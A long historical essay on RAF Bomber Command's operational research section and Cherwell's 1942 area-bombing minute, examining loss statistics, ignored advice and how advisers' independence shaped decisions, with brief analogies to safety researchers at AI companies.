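Many senior officers rejected Butt's report outright, as Gordon notes, even though Bomber Command had already concluded in April 1940, in a passage Wakelam quotes, that the average night crew could not be relied on to find a target except in the very best visibility. Days after that conclusion, the Air Ministry told the command to concentrate on night raids anyway, because German fighters were destroying too many bombers by day. Butt's report later added figures, which reached the Prime Minister.

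Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, took them seriously. On 11 September he recommended to Churchill that Bomber Command should have an operational research section, and by the end of the month Dickins had seven scientists. Sir Richard Peirse, who then led the command, had already set their goal, which was to increase the bombs on target for each aircraft lost. In symbols,

bombs on target per aircraft lost = (bomb load × share of aircraft reaching the target) / share of aircraft lost

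If two aircraft in nine reached the target and 4 per cent failed to return, the command delivered between five and six bomb loads for each aircraft it lost. Doubling the accuracy or halving the losses would double this ratio. It was a good guide for scientists because they could measure each part of it. But a load of bombs dropped on a suburb raised the ratio as much as a load dropped on an oil plant.

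### Collisions and a warning radar

Dyson joined the section on 25 July 1943, aged 19, after two years at Cambridge. He worked on losses under Reuben Smeed, who assigned him to study collisions. The bombers flew to Germany in a dense stream so that the Germans could not use radar to pick them off one at a time. Crews kept edging out of the stream because they often saw other bombers nearly hit them and almost never saw a fighter. Smeed thought fighters were the greater danger, but he had been too busy to collect evidence.

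Dyson first tried theory, using a formula from physics:

collision rate for one bomber = density of bombers × average relative speed × area within which two bombers would touch

He could estimate the density only to within a factor of ten, so the formula gave no useful prediction, only an upper limit. With all three quantities set to their highest values, collisions would destroy 1 per cent of the aircraft on each raid, while total losses were about 5 per cent.

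He then counted seven collisions between heavy bombers over Germany that the aircraft had survived. He had excluded an eighth, between two fast Mosquitoes over Munich, after one of the pilots confessed that they had been having a mock dogfight. On training flights over England, there had been three fatal collisions for every non-fatal one. If the same ratio held over Germany, 21 fatal collisions had destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). That is a loss rate of 0.07 per cent, about one-seventieth of the total loss rate.

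The three-to-one ratio is the weak step. According to the Air Ministry's historians, the section thought collisions over Britain were too few, and the conditions too different, to be any guide. But late in the war the analysts found from better evidence that 64 per cent of bombers involved in collisions over enemy territory went missing, not far from Dyson's three in four. The section's formal reports were more cautious than Dyson and put the loss at no more than 0.2 per cent. Harris, who had succeeded Peirse in February 1942, relied on that estimate when he ordered the streams to close up.

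Dyson next studied MONICA, a radar in the bomber's tail that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came close behind. He had to find out whether bombers that carried it got home more often. A plain comparison would have misled him because the command gave MONICA mostly to Halifaxes, which usually had higher losses than Lancasters, and tended to send Halifaxes on the less dangerous raids.

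He therefore divided the records into small groups, such as the Halifaxes that went to Bremen on one night, and compared like with like inside each. Suppose a group has N aircraft, of which n carry MONICA and d fail to return. If MONICA makes no difference, the expected number of losses among the aircraft that carry it is

e = n × d / N

and the usual formula for the variance, which measures how far chance alone may move the result, is

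v = n (N − n) d (N − d) / (N² (N − 1))

Dyson subtracted the expected losses from the actual losses in each group, added up the differences, and added up the variances. An invented example shows why the grouping matters.

| Group | Aircraft sent | With MONICA | Lost | Lost with MONICA | Expected, if MONICA has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifaxes | 200 | 150 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Lancasters | 200 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
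| All aircraft in one group | 400 | 200 | 20 | 11 | 10 |

Within each aircraft type, MONICA makes no difference to the loss rate, but pooling the types makes the radar look harmful, with a loss rate of 5.5 per cent for aircraft that have it and 4.5 per cent for the others. The two variances add up to about 3.6, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9, so chance could easily move the total losses by two aircraft either way. With so few losses, Dyson could have missed a device that saved one bomber in six, so he needed the records of many raids.

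Dyson's total came out slightly above zero and smaller than the square root of the variance. He concluded that MONICA was worthless and that the crews, who found its false alarms maddening, had been right to switch it off, as they usually did. The calculation supports the first conclusion better than the second. If most crews had switched the set off, aircraft with and without it would have had the same losses even if it worked well. Dyson does not say whether he allowed for this. He had still shown that fitting MONICA saved nobody, which the command needed to know before it fitted any more.

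### Thirty operations

The command told its crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations. Dyson tested this in the same way, by comparing the losses of experienced and inexperienced crews on each raid, and found no difference.

Bomber crews normally flew a tour of 30 operations. If a crew runs the same risk p on every one, the chance that it completes the tour is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30 times. At 5 per cent,

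0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

so about 21 crews in a hundred would finish.

| Loss on each raid | Crews left after 10 raids | After 30 | After 60, the Pathfinders' double tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 16% |
| 4% | 66% | 29% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |

Dyson puts the actual chance of surviving a tour at about 25 per cent, which corresponds to losing 4.5 per cent of crews on each raid. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from raid to raid, as Dyson found. At a 5 per cent loss rate, a crew that had flown ten operations had a 36 per cent chance of surviving the other twenty. Its chance had been 21 per cent at the start, and it rose only because the crew had fewer operations left to fly.

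The section had earlier found the opposite. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, it studied pilots who had gone missing. Those who had made fewer than three introductory trips before attacking main targets had lasted about two operations, while those who had made six had lasted about eight. The command promptly gave new Halifax captains more training flights and easier first missions. The method was cruder than Dyson's because it left out pilots who were still alive, but the finding may well have been true at the time. 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* reprints passages from Dyson's 1979 memoir, in which he accepts that experience had helped in 1942 but had stopped helping by 1944. He recalls that everybody warmly accepted the earlier result, but says the command never accepted the later one.

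This is understandable because the command could order extra training, but if experience no longer helped, there was nothing it could order. Officers would also have had to stop telling crews that experience helped, a belief that kept up their morale.

### Guns that fired upwards

The finding that novices and veterans were dying at the same rate also suggested that something was killing them that skill could not avoid. German night fighters carried cannon that pointed upwards at about 60 degrees. The pilot flew underneath the bomber, where its crew could not see him, and fired into it. The Germans called the system *Schräge Musik*, "crooked music", and by Dyson's account it destroyed thousands of bombers.

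The analysts also had evidence from the few airmen who got home after a fighter had shot them down, most of whom told Smeed that they had seen nothing. In the interview *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, Dyson called the failure to put this evidence together "our own stupidity" and said that it was not the command's fault. In a 2006 essay he called it the section's greatest failure. But he wrote in his 1979 memoir that the section had a theory of upward-firing guns to explain why experience no longer helped, which is harder to reconcile with these accounts. Perhaps someone had suggested the theory and nobody had followed it up. In any case, the command took no countermeasures.

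The Air Ministry's historians record a related lapse. For each raid the section mapped the bombers' routes, the interceptions and the observed losses. Its analysts also studied intercepted German radio traffic, which showed where the fighters had gone, but they did not add the fighters' movements to the maps until early 1944. The historians think the analysts would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if they had done so earlier.

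Both failures were in the analysis. Better access to the squadrons, which Dyson and most of his colleagues could rarely visit, might have made up for them, but more courage in front of Harris would not have.

### Turrets and escape hatches

Smeed and Dyson proposed removing two of each bomber's gun turrets to reduce losses. The gunners seldom saw the fighters that killed them, and the turrets were heavy and slowed the aircraft. Dyson thought that without the turrets a bomber would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. The crew would fall from seven to five, so even if the command lost just as many aircraft, it would lose two-sevenths fewer men.

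Officers could have reasonably objected to removing the gun turrets. Gunners were also lookouts, and German pilots might have grown bolder if they knew that nobody could shoot back. The analysts had no trial results to answer these objections, but the command had run trials on smaller questions. To test a de-icing paste, it had half the force spread the paste on all the wings and control surfaces and the other half on the control surfaces alone, then compared losses. Flying a few squadrons without turrets would have settled this argument in much the same way. According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press the idea on Harris, who might even have listened.

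Dyson shared an office with Mike O'Loughlin, who studied how men escaped from falling bombers. In the memoir Dyson writes that about 50 per cent of the crew escaped from American bombers shot down by day, 25 per cent from Halifaxes and Stirlings, and 15 per cent from Lancasters. The Americans had daylight and perhaps more warning, but Halifaxes and Lancasters flew in the same conditions. A Halifax's escape hatch was 24 inches wide and a Lancaster's 22, and men had to get through in the dark, wearing flying suits and parachute harnesses. If Lancaster crews had escaped as often as Halifax crews, 70 more men would have lived for every hundred Lancasters shot down.

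Dyson was sure that the hatch was the explanation, but the section's formal report offered several possible causes for its figures of 11 per cent for Lancasters, 17 for Stirlings and 29 for Halifaxes. The Lancaster was narrow and hard to move about in, its rear exit was poor, and it may have been more likely to break up. It also flew higher, where men who took off their oxygen masks were in danger. The section suggested a new hatch in the rear floor and a review of all the others.

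Dyson's accounts of the outcome differ. In the memoir, he writes that O'Loughlin struggled alone for two years and "ultimately" succeeded. In a 1998 interview, *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, he says that O'Loughlin never succeeded before the war ended. Either way, few crews can have benefited.

He blamed commanders who were not seriously concerned, but the history of another safety measure suggests that indifference was not the only obstacle. The section believed that many bombers burned because a single shot had ignited the vapour in a half-empty fuel tank, and it wanted nitrogen in the tanks to prevent this. The laboratory at Farnborough fired one incendiary round into each of two test tanks, and both exploded. In April 1943 Bomber Command demanded the system for all its four-engined aircraft as soon as possible. The first bomber to carry it flew on operations a year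 later, with defects, and little more had come of it by the end of the war.

### Dickins and the five-mile circle

Dyson attributes the failure of the advice to Dickins's position. Blackett, he wrote, had two enormous advantages. He was a famous physicist with a safe university job, so he could threaten to resign if the Navy ignored him. He had also been a naval officer in the First World War, and the admirals respected him. Dickins was a career civil servant who could not make that threat, and Dyson says that Harris had no respect for him. Dickins's career therefore depended on telling Harris what he wanted to hear, and he supplied "information rather than advice".

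Dyson recalls in his memoir that he was in Dickins's office when a sergeant brought in a plot of the bombs that had fallen in a raid on Frankfurt, with the usual three-mile circle drawn round the aiming point. Dickins remarked that there were awfully few bombs inside the circle and told her to change it to a five-mile circle before the plot went to Harris. The larger circle has nearly three times the area. Butt had used the same five-mile circle in 1941, so Harris would have been judging his crews by a standard two years old.

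The Ministry of Aircraft Production, not the RAF, paid the section's scientists, to make their advice independent. This evidently did little to make Dickins independent, since he still needed Harris's good opinion to do his job. A safety researcher whose savings and next job both depend on an AI company is in an even weaker position.

In another interview, *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, Dyson called Dickins "spineless" and said the section had no contact with Blackett. He thought the command's secrecy was aimed more at people like Blackett than at the Germans. This was his impression as a young analyst, and he offers no document to support it.

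Dyson's theory is plausible, but it does not fully fit the other commands. Larnder was an engineer without a university chair, yet Coastal Command's section was frank under both him and Blackett. Dyson also mentions no occasion when Blackett threatened to resign. Blackett's naval past and reputation probably mattered more from day to day, because they got him a hearing before any question of resigning arose.

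### The Essen report and Harris's order

Wakelam's evidence comes from the minutes that officers wrote to one another on the section's reports. The fullest set concerns the July 1942 report on 12 attacks on Essen between March and June. The report's most awkward finding was that weaker crews might be holding back. More encouragingly, later crews found it easier to press on if the first crews bombed accurately and close together.

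The section recommended a denser attack and more practice with the radio navigation aid Gee. It also recommended flares to light a checkpoint from which crews could make a short timed run, and marker bombs that selected crews would drop on the aiming point. On 17 July the chief navigation officer called the report "most constructive" and singled out the remarks about morale. Three days later the group captain in charge of operations wrote that the command had "proved conclusively the inefficacy of our present methods of attacking Essen". Sir Robert Saundby, the senior staff officer, endorsed the report on 24 July and wanted the whole command to have it. On 19 August Harris had it sent to the groups, with instructions to study it and use it when they next briefed crews for Essen.

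The report is dated 26 July, after all three officers had commented, so they had presumably read a draft. Harris issued his order about a month after the first comment. No one seems to have softened the passage about weaker crews, and officers agreed that attacks they had planned had failed.

Dickins's claim that his commanders always welcomed frank advice is consistent with this. It appears in a post-war report that Wakelam (2020), in *Harris's Scientists*, describes as the scientists' own account of their mandate, work and contributions. Like most such accounts, the report is not entirely neutral.

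The files contain better evidence in Dickins's favor than his own testimony. He was the first to propose using Oboe to mark targets. Oboe was a very accurate system in which ground stations guided an aircraft and told its crew when to release their bombs. It could handle only a few aircraft at a time, so its designers had not thought of it as an aid for a large force. Dickins suggested that those few aircraft drop markers for the rest. Bomber Command backed the idea at once and used Oboe in a very successful raid on Essen in March 1943. A few such raids did many times more damage than all the earlier ones. The proposal doesn't show that Dickins told Harris things he didn't want to hear, but it does show that he was useful.

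Wakelam's *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006) concludes that Harris and his senior officers relied on the scientists in many important decisions. Copp agrees in *Bomber Command Strategy* (2017) that Harris relied on their analysis throughout the war, but he supervised Wakelam's thesis, so the two judgements are not fully independent. Harris wrote afterwards that many problems could not have been solved without the operational research section, and that more airmen would have died in solving others.

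### Advice taken and advice left

Much of the disagreement comes from what each man could see. Officers wrote minutes only on reports Dickins had sent them, so Wakelam's files cannot contain the proposals Dickins kept back. Dyson knew about some of those, but he arrived a year after the Essen report and worked well below the level at which Harris and Dickins talked. His memory also varies between tellings, as it does over the hatch. He is a strong witness to his own calculations but less reliable on what other people were thinking.

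Setting the findings side by side gets further than choosing between the two witnesses.

| Finding or proposal | What the command did |
|---|---|
| Bombers should cross the target close together (1941–42) | Ordered it, and by the end of the war flew ten times as densely as the section had first asked |
| New Halifax captains go missing soonest (1942) | Gave them more preparation |
| Weaving to avoid heavy anti-aircraft fire over the target does not help (1943) | Harris told all his groups so in May 1943 |
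| Collisions are a minor risk (1943) | Harris ordered the streams to close up |
| Nitrogen would prevent fires in fuel tanks | Demanded it and hardly got it |
| Split the force and vary the routes (by early 1944) | Put it off, agreed, then ignored it over Nuremberg |
| Experience no longer protects crews (1944) | Never accepted it, by Dyson's account |
| Take out two turrets | Nothing; Dickins did not press it, by Dyson's account |
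| Lancaster crews need better escape hatches | Little or nothing before the end of the war |

Bomber Command acted on findings that helped it do what it was already doing. Harris even took the advice to have crews fly straight through anti-aircraft fire in a tight stream, which they would hate because it felt like suicide to many of them. The advice the command did not act on would have weakened the crews' faith in experience or in their gunners, or required someone else to alter the aircraft.

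The advice to split the force falls between the two groups of findings. The section had long worried that the raids were too predictable, and it had proposed several smaller forces or widely separated routes. By the Air Ministry's account, headquarters saw the point but did not want to change tactics until it was sure that the old ones no longer worked. On 10 February 1944 Dickins sent Saundby a paper on the subject. A committee endorsed it, and Harris replied on 25 February that he agreed and that most of it had already been in their minds. The order went to the bomber groups on 22 March.

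Eight days later Harris sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg. They flew a straight leg of some 250 miles that passed close to two beacons where German fighters gathered, and there were no diversionary raids. Wakelam counts 95 aircraft that did not return, or 12 per cent. At the usual loss rate of 5 per cent, the number would have been about 40. Nobody can say that the new tactics would have prevented the extra losses, but losses steadily declined in other raids that spring when the command followed them. Dickins had met all of Blackett's terms for an adviser, since he had given correct written advice in time and his commander had agreed with it.

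### Berlin and the limits of the remit

The Air Ministry's historians say that the section did not try to study which kinds of target to attack. Judging by their titles, none of the 21 chapters that LMH Archive lists for Dickins's post-war report is about whether to bomb cities. Dyson thought that the command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that Blackett would have done so. Blackett did argue against bombing cities in 1942, while he was at the Admiralty, but he lost the argument.

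But the section could have said a good deal about the campaign against Berlin within its remit. Harris opened that campaign on 18 November 1943, expecting it to force Germany out of the war. On the first night the command sent 444 bombers to Berlin and lost nine, or one for every 49 sorties. On the last, 24 March 1944, it lost 72 of 791, or one for every 11. Unless accuracy had improved more than fourfold, Peirse's ratio of bombs on target to aircraft lost had fallen, and Dyson recalls seeing by January that the bombs were widely scattered. The command lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 men in the 16 raids.

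Cloud hid Berlin from reconnaissance aircraft for weeks, so Harris could tell himself that the damage was greater than it looked. Strong winds also scattered the last raid and made its losses heavier than they need have been. Still, the losses were not in doubt, and the section reported on them every month. It responded with the February paper on tactics, which explained how to keep bombing Berlin with fewer losses. Neither witness can say whether Dickins ever privately suggested to Harris that he should stop.

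Harris did use the section's figures in arguments about strategy when he wanted to. On 31 December 1943 he asked Saundby for a paper on how Bomber Command might support the invasion of France, and told him to emphasise that precise attacks by heavy bombers were as a rule ineffective and that railways were "an entirely unprofitable target". In February the headquarters planning the air side of the invasion proposed attacking railway yards, and reckoned on one ton of bombs per acre. The section's scientists allowed for aircraft that turned back and bombs that fell wide, and estimated that a 50-acre yard would need 110 sorties with Oboe, or well over a thousand with H2S, a radar that bombers carried to see the ground. Harris attached their calculations to his objections.

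Nothing suggests that the scientists distorted their figures. Oboe attacks on French and Belgian railway yards that spring missed by 680 yards on average, and the command had to send 1.72 times the weight of bombs it had first planned. But seven of the 11 railway yards in that study needed no further attack, and the Air Ministry's historians call the railway raids highly successful. Harris had asked for the scientists' estimate because he expected to like the answer, and nobody asked them for a similar estimate of what it would take to destroy Berlin.

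### What Dickins lacked

A secure job elsewhere would have made it easier for Dickins to speak up about Berlin or the turrets, but it would not have made Harris agree. A threat to resign works only if the commander would miss the adviser or if other people would ask why he had gone. Few people outside Bomber Command had heard of Dickins, and if he had resigned over the turrets, the Ministry of Aircraft Production would have sent another civil servant. Blackett was famous enough that his departure would have caused a small scandal.

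The analysts under Dickins also had to send all their advice to Harris through him, and he could drop a finding without giving a reason or leaving a record. At Coastal Command, Larnder's procedure required officers to attach their objections to a scientist's report instead of blocking it. Neither command seems to have had a similar rule protecting junior scientists from their own chief. Under such a rule, Smeed's proposal on turrets could have gone to Harris with Dickins's doubts attached, and Harris would at least have had to refuse it himself.

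The Operational Research Section circulated its analyses of individual raids only within Bomber Command, so outsiders did not routinely see them. The Air Ministry could count the missing aircraft, but the explanation of a failed raid stayed with the staff who had planned it. Smeed used to say that in their business a man could get something done or get the credit for it, but not both. Dyson admired the remark and applied it to a friend who worked quietly with the squadrons. It may also describe Dickins, who got Oboe marking adopted and perhaps judged that he could not win an argument about Berlin. If so, he made that judgement alone, and neither Portal nor Churchill had any way of knowing that there was a case to be made.

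## One adviser to the Prime Minister or many analysts in the commands

Dickins could speak to nobody above Harris, but Frederick Lindemann could write to Churchill whenever he liked. Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, had been Churchill's friend for twenty years. When Churchill returned to the Admiralty in September 1939, Lindemann went with him and set up S-branch, a statistical office that compiled figures independently of the services. In May 1940 both men and the office moved to Downing Street. Ruane (2022) counts more than 2,000 written minutes from Cherwell to Churchill between 1940 and 1945, and Churchill regularly asked him, "Prof 10 lines please". Cherwell saw decrypted German signals and commented on secret papers that had nothing to do with science. Churchill's doctor, Lord Moran, could not imagine Churchill listening to any other scientist if Cherwell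 had died during the war.

Henry Tizard, who had led the committee behind Britain's radar, was a senior adviser on air matters but did not belong to Churchill's circle. In an interview for The Santiago Boys, the historian David Edgerton describes how Tizard worked behind the scenes to make operational research central to the war effort. Tizard's colleagues often met at the Athenaeum, a London club. A. V. Hill, who found Blackett his first post in a command, had organised a register of some 7,000 scientists and their specialities, according to the International Churchill Society (2022). Men like Tizard and Hill could get a scientist into a headquarters, but they had much more trouble getting a paper to the Prime Minister.

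Cherwell was good at catching other people's mistakes. In 1941 he had Butt check the bomber crews' claims. The year before, he had disputed the Air Ministry's estimate of the German air force's strength. Air Intelligence counted twelve fighting aircraft in each German squadron, but Cherwell thought there were nine, with three in reserve. A judge, Mr Justice Singleton, held an inquiry. The physicist R. V. Jones, whose 1986 lecture appears in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 41* (2008), told Singleton to trust the RAF's records of German radio call signs, which covered 80 to 90 per cent of the long-range bombers. The inquiry cut the estimate of German front-line strength by a quarter, as Cherwell had argued.

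### The minute of 30 March 1942

By early 1942 Bomber Command had achieved little in two years of raids, and the Admiralty wanted some of the command's aircraft for the war at sea. Hill, who was also a Member of Parliament, told the Commons that Britain had lost about as much production in the worst month of German bombing as over the Easter holidays. On 29 March Churchill cabled Roosevelt that he found it very hard to take six more squadrons from Harris. The next day Cherwell sent Churchill a one-page calculation of the damage bombing could do to German housing.

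It multiplies five quantities:

people made homeless = bombers built × sorties per bomber × tons per sortie × share of bombs that hit towns × people made homeless per ton

Cherwell took the last quantity from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places, where a ton of bombs had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and driven out 100 to 200 people. He expected each bomber to fly about 14 sorties in its life with about three tons of bombs on each, or roughly 40 tons in all, and British factories to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. The 58 German towns of more than 100,000 people had 22 million residents, about a third of the German population. If half the bombs fell on those towns, most of the residents would lose their homes.

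He also wrote that investigation seemed to show people minded losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and he thought the RAF should be able to do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns. He had little doubt that this "would break the spirit of the people".

Sir Archibald Sinclair, the Air Secretary, and Portal, the head of the RAF, called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing". They also told Churchill that it would hold only if the factories delivered the bombers, each bomber survived 13 or 14 sorties, half the bombs hit their targets, and nobody diverted the force to other work.

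### The objections

Tizard doubted each of these conditions. The production programme to June 1943 was for 8,804 Wellingtons and heavy bombers, 689 of them for Coastal Command. From experience, he expected at most 85 per cent of any programme to be met, so he allowed Bomber Command 7,000. If each bomber flew 14 sorties and was then lost, the command would end the period no larger than it began, which he considered unthinkable. He therefore halved the tonnage. The radio aid Gee had a limited range and would be useful for only a limited time, and he expected no new radar aids before April 1943, so he estimated that a quarter of the bombs would reach the towns instead of half.

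The last two rows of the table convert both men's figures into the number of people affected, using Cherwell's rate of 100 to 200 people per ton.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped on Germany | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that hits the towns | 50% | 25% |
| Tons that hit the towns | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, by simple multiplication | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |
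| Share of the 22 million made homeless, allowing for overlap | 60 to 84% | 20 to 37% |

Overlap matters because a bomb that lands on ruins makes nobody homeless. Cherwell assumed that 40 tons would do 40 times the damage of one. If the bombs fall at random over the towns, Poisson's formula gives the share of people who keep their homes as e^(−m), where m is the number made homeless before allowing for overlap, divided by the towns' population of 22 million. This correction lowers Cherwell's figure, but on his other assumptions most people in the towns still lose their homes. His weakest number was the share of bombs on target, which Butt's report should have made him doubt.

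Tizard sent his memorandum to Cherwell and Sinclair on 20 April. He concluded that the bombing policy could not be decisive by the middle of 1943, and he feared that Britain might lose the war at sea in the meantime. But he told Sinclair that he did not fundamentally disagree with the policy. He thought it needed the force the Air Staff had once proposed, 4,000 front-line aircraft and 1,000 new heavy bombers a month.

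Cherwell replied two days later that he had used round figures, partly to save Churchill the arithmetic. His main answer was that even a campaign matching Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany (*Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, Zuckerman Archive, 1942). Tizard had not denied this, but he thought bombing could be catastrophic for the towns without being decisive in the war.

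Blackett, newly arrived at the Admiralty, studied Cherwell's minute separately and judged its estimate six times too high. He went further than Tizard in opposing area bombing, because he objected on principle to attacking civilians and also thought it a poor use of aircraft. In his Liberator paper of February 1943, he measured what an aircraft could achieve in its lifetime, as Cherwell had done in the minute. Tizard's figures implied that a bomber sent to Germany would make perhaps 700 to 1,400 people homeless in its lifetime, while Blackett's implied that a Liberator over the Atlantic would save 16 ships.

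Nobody in this exchange tested the assumption that destroying houses would damage morale, although evidence existed. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman had been surveying Hull and Birmingham, and Cherwell had used some of their answers before they finished. Their report, dated 8 April, found no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. Bernal later wrote, in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61* (Zuckerman Archive, 1961), that Cherwell reasoned that if the raids had not much affected morale and production in Birmingham, German cities would need much heavier bombing. On that reasoning, evidence that a British town had withstood bombing could not have counted against the policy.

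Blackett advised estimating the effect of small changes, but Cherwell took a town that had lost a tenth of its houses and scaled the result up tenfold. This contrast is one way to understand the charge in Kirby and Capey's *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (1997) that the campaign was justified partly by a misapplication of operational research.

### What the post-war survey found

The best-known verdict on the minute comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist and wartime civil servant. In his 1960 Godkin lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government*, he said that Tizard had judged the minute's estimate to be five times too high and Blackett six times. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), he added that the bombing survey after the war had shown it to be ten times too high.

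The first two numbers are fairly well supported. Tizard's memorandum implies a factor of four, because he expected 50,000 tons on the towns where Cherwell expected 200,000. The third number is less well supported. In a letter to Lord Birkenhead, Cherwell's biographer, Zuckerman traced the claim to a lecture by Blackett and noted that the American survey's report on housing does not mention an overestimate by Cherwell (Zuckerman Archive, *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*, 1961). Zuckerman had sided with Tizard in 1942, so he had no obvious reason to protect Cherwell.

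Blackett may have compared the survey's damage figures with Cherwell's forecast. This would be reasonable, but the forecast assumed that Britain would build 10,000 bombers and use them for nothing else. In 1942 Bomber Command seldom had many more than 400 aircraft in its front line, and it gave up six squadrons to Coastal Command. Some of the gap between forecast and result therefore arose because Britain didn't do what Cherwell had proposed. The objections of April 1942 are a fairer test of his arithmetic, because Tizard was judging the same programme at the same time, and they still count against it. Even Ruane, who gives Cherwell much credit, writes that he "badly miscalculated the potency of area bombing".

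### Snow's parable and its critics

Snow thought the affair showed the danger of having one scientist, whoever he was, among people who could not judge his science. To explain why Cherwell won, Snow remarked that Tizard was sure Cherwell was wrong but "had nothing so simple and unified to put in its place" (quoted in Wilkie, 1994, *Massacre by miscalculation*). *Salesmen in Power* (1961), The Spectator's review of Snow's book, took his side and called Cherwell "clever but shallow".

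Blackett had already told the story in February 1960, in his lecture "Tizard and the Science of War" to the Institute for Strategic Studies. He was defending a friend, and the Royal Society's catalogue entry for the lecture, *Tizard and the Science of War* (1960), quotes a letter in which he wrote that he wanted to show "what a terrific amount Tizard did for the country". But he took some care over the lecture. The Royal Society's *Correspondence re Blackett's Tizard Memorial Lecture, 1960* (1960) lists substantial comments on the draft from Noble Frankland, one of the official historians of the bombing offensive.

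Snow was less careful, and his errors make the story neater and Cherwell look worse. In Wilkie's retelling, Cherwell promised in his paper to destroy half the houses in every German town of 50,000 people or more, but the minute covered 58 towns of more than 100,000. Snow also claimed that everyone agreed the offensive was not worth concentrating on if Tizard and Blackett were right, which Cherwell's letter of 22 April contradicts. Tizard did not vanish from government for the rest of the war either. In 1943 he was still telling the Air Ministry that it needed a full-time scientific adviser.

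Langworth defends Cherwell in *Frederick Lindemann*. The Air Staff had worked out its area-bombing strategy in late 1941, he writes, so the minute reinforced the case for an existing policy. Churchill also had other scientific advisers, and his private secretary, Jock Colville, recalled that even people Churchill loved seldom persuaded him unless their argument impressed him. Nor did Cherwell get everything he wanted. The historian Antoine Capet, whom Langworth quotes, sees a row between serious people over how to divide the bombers, after which Coastal Command received enough to clear the approaches to Britain of U-boats by the end of 1943.

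The documents mostly support Langworth on the origin of the policy. In September 1941 the Air Staff calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, and Portal told Churchill that such a force could win the war in six months. The order to attack cities went to Bomber Command on 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before Cherwell wrote. The Zuckerman Archive's *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42* (1942) shows an Air Ministry officer comparing Cherwell's tonnage with an estimate by the airman Arthur Tedder and finding only slight differences. The RAF had made much the same calculation without Cherwell, so Wilkie's claim that hundreds of thousands of Germans died because of an error in an Oxford professor's arithmetic is too strong.

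However, Langworth overstates how settled the policy was when he says that the War Cabinet approved it in February. Churchill had agreed to resume the offensive, but the Chiefs of Staff could not agree on what to recommend, and the Defence Committee, which had accepted area bombing in principle in 1941, never ruled on the new plan. Churchill was still deciding how many bombers Harris would keep when he received Cherwell's minute, which probably did more to protect the command's aircraft than to determine its targets.

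Harris's actions counted for more than either man's calculations. On the night of 30 May he sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne, many of them from training units, and heavily damaged about a third of the city's area. On 17 June he wrote directly to Churchill and asked for the return of every bomber in Coastal Command, which he called "merely an obstacle to victory".

### When analysts moved the bombers

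Kirby and Capey find that the views of civilian operational researchers proved decisive on two occasions when Bomber Command's aircraft went to other work, once in the war against the U-boats and once in Overlord, the invasion of France.

Blackett's figures on Liberators belong to the first, while the second rested largely on Zuckerman's work. According to the statistics magazine Significance, Zuckerman followed the armies in the Mediterranean to inspect bomb damage, sometimes without official approval, and concluded from Sicily and Italy that damaging parts of a railway network did more good than attempts at precision bombing. Back in Britain, he argued for the same approach before the invasion and clashed with commanders over it. The spring raids on French and Belgian railway yards went ahead although Harris had used his own section's calculations to oppose them.

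"Decisive" may be too strong for the U-boat case. The Admiralty had been demanding long-range aircraft since early 1942, before Blackett had any Liberator figures, and heavy shipping losses would have strengthened its claim without him. In both cases, though, the analyst worked for someone who stood to gain from the finding. The Admiralty wanted aircraft, and the invasion commanders wanted the railways cut. Both were senior enough to present a calculation where Harris could not block it.

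Over Berlin the Admiralty had the same motive but not the analyses, which stayed inside Bomber Command.

### Who could check whom

| Person | Route to the top in 1942–43 |
|---|---|
| Cherwell | Minutes straight to Churchill |
| Harris | Personal minutes to Churchill |
| Tizard | Papers to the Air Secretary and to Cherwell |
| Blackett | The Admiralty, and in February 1943 a Cabinet committee |
| Hill | Speeches in the Commons, without secret figures |
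| Dickins | Harris |

Churchill circulated Cherwell's minute to the Defence Committee on 9 April, eleven days before Tizard finished his objections. Tizard then sent them to Cherwell himself and to the minister whose air force stood to benefit, neither of whom had any reason to press them on Churchill. Under the procedure Larnder later described at Coastal Command, a paper would have gone up with comments from the people it concerned. Cherwell's minutes went to Churchill without such comments. Their ten-line form made them useful to Churchill but left little room for anyone's doubts, though Cherwell did state his assumption about the share of bombs on target.

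The decision about the atomic bomb had the same weakness, without the personal quarrel. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt offered to develop the weapon jointly. Cherwell wanted Britain to have it alone, and Churchill turned the offer down. Ruane writes that most other government scientists would have told Churchill that Cherwell was too optimistic about what Britain could do alone, but Churchill did not ask them. A year later even Cherwell accepted a joint project, but by then the Americans would take Britain only as a junior partner. An AI company runs a similar risk if its chief executive relies on one trusted scientist to judge a model's dangers, because the safety researchers who could correct that judgement may never learn what it was.

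The analysts in the commands could catch errors such as Cherwell's because they worked from records of what aircraft had done, and their colleagues could check their working. But each section saw only its own command's records. Dickins had the figures on Bomber Command's accuracy, R.E.8 had those on damage, and Blackett had Coastal Command's figures on ships. There was no central research body, so it was nobody's job to compare them and ask where the next hundred aircraft should go.

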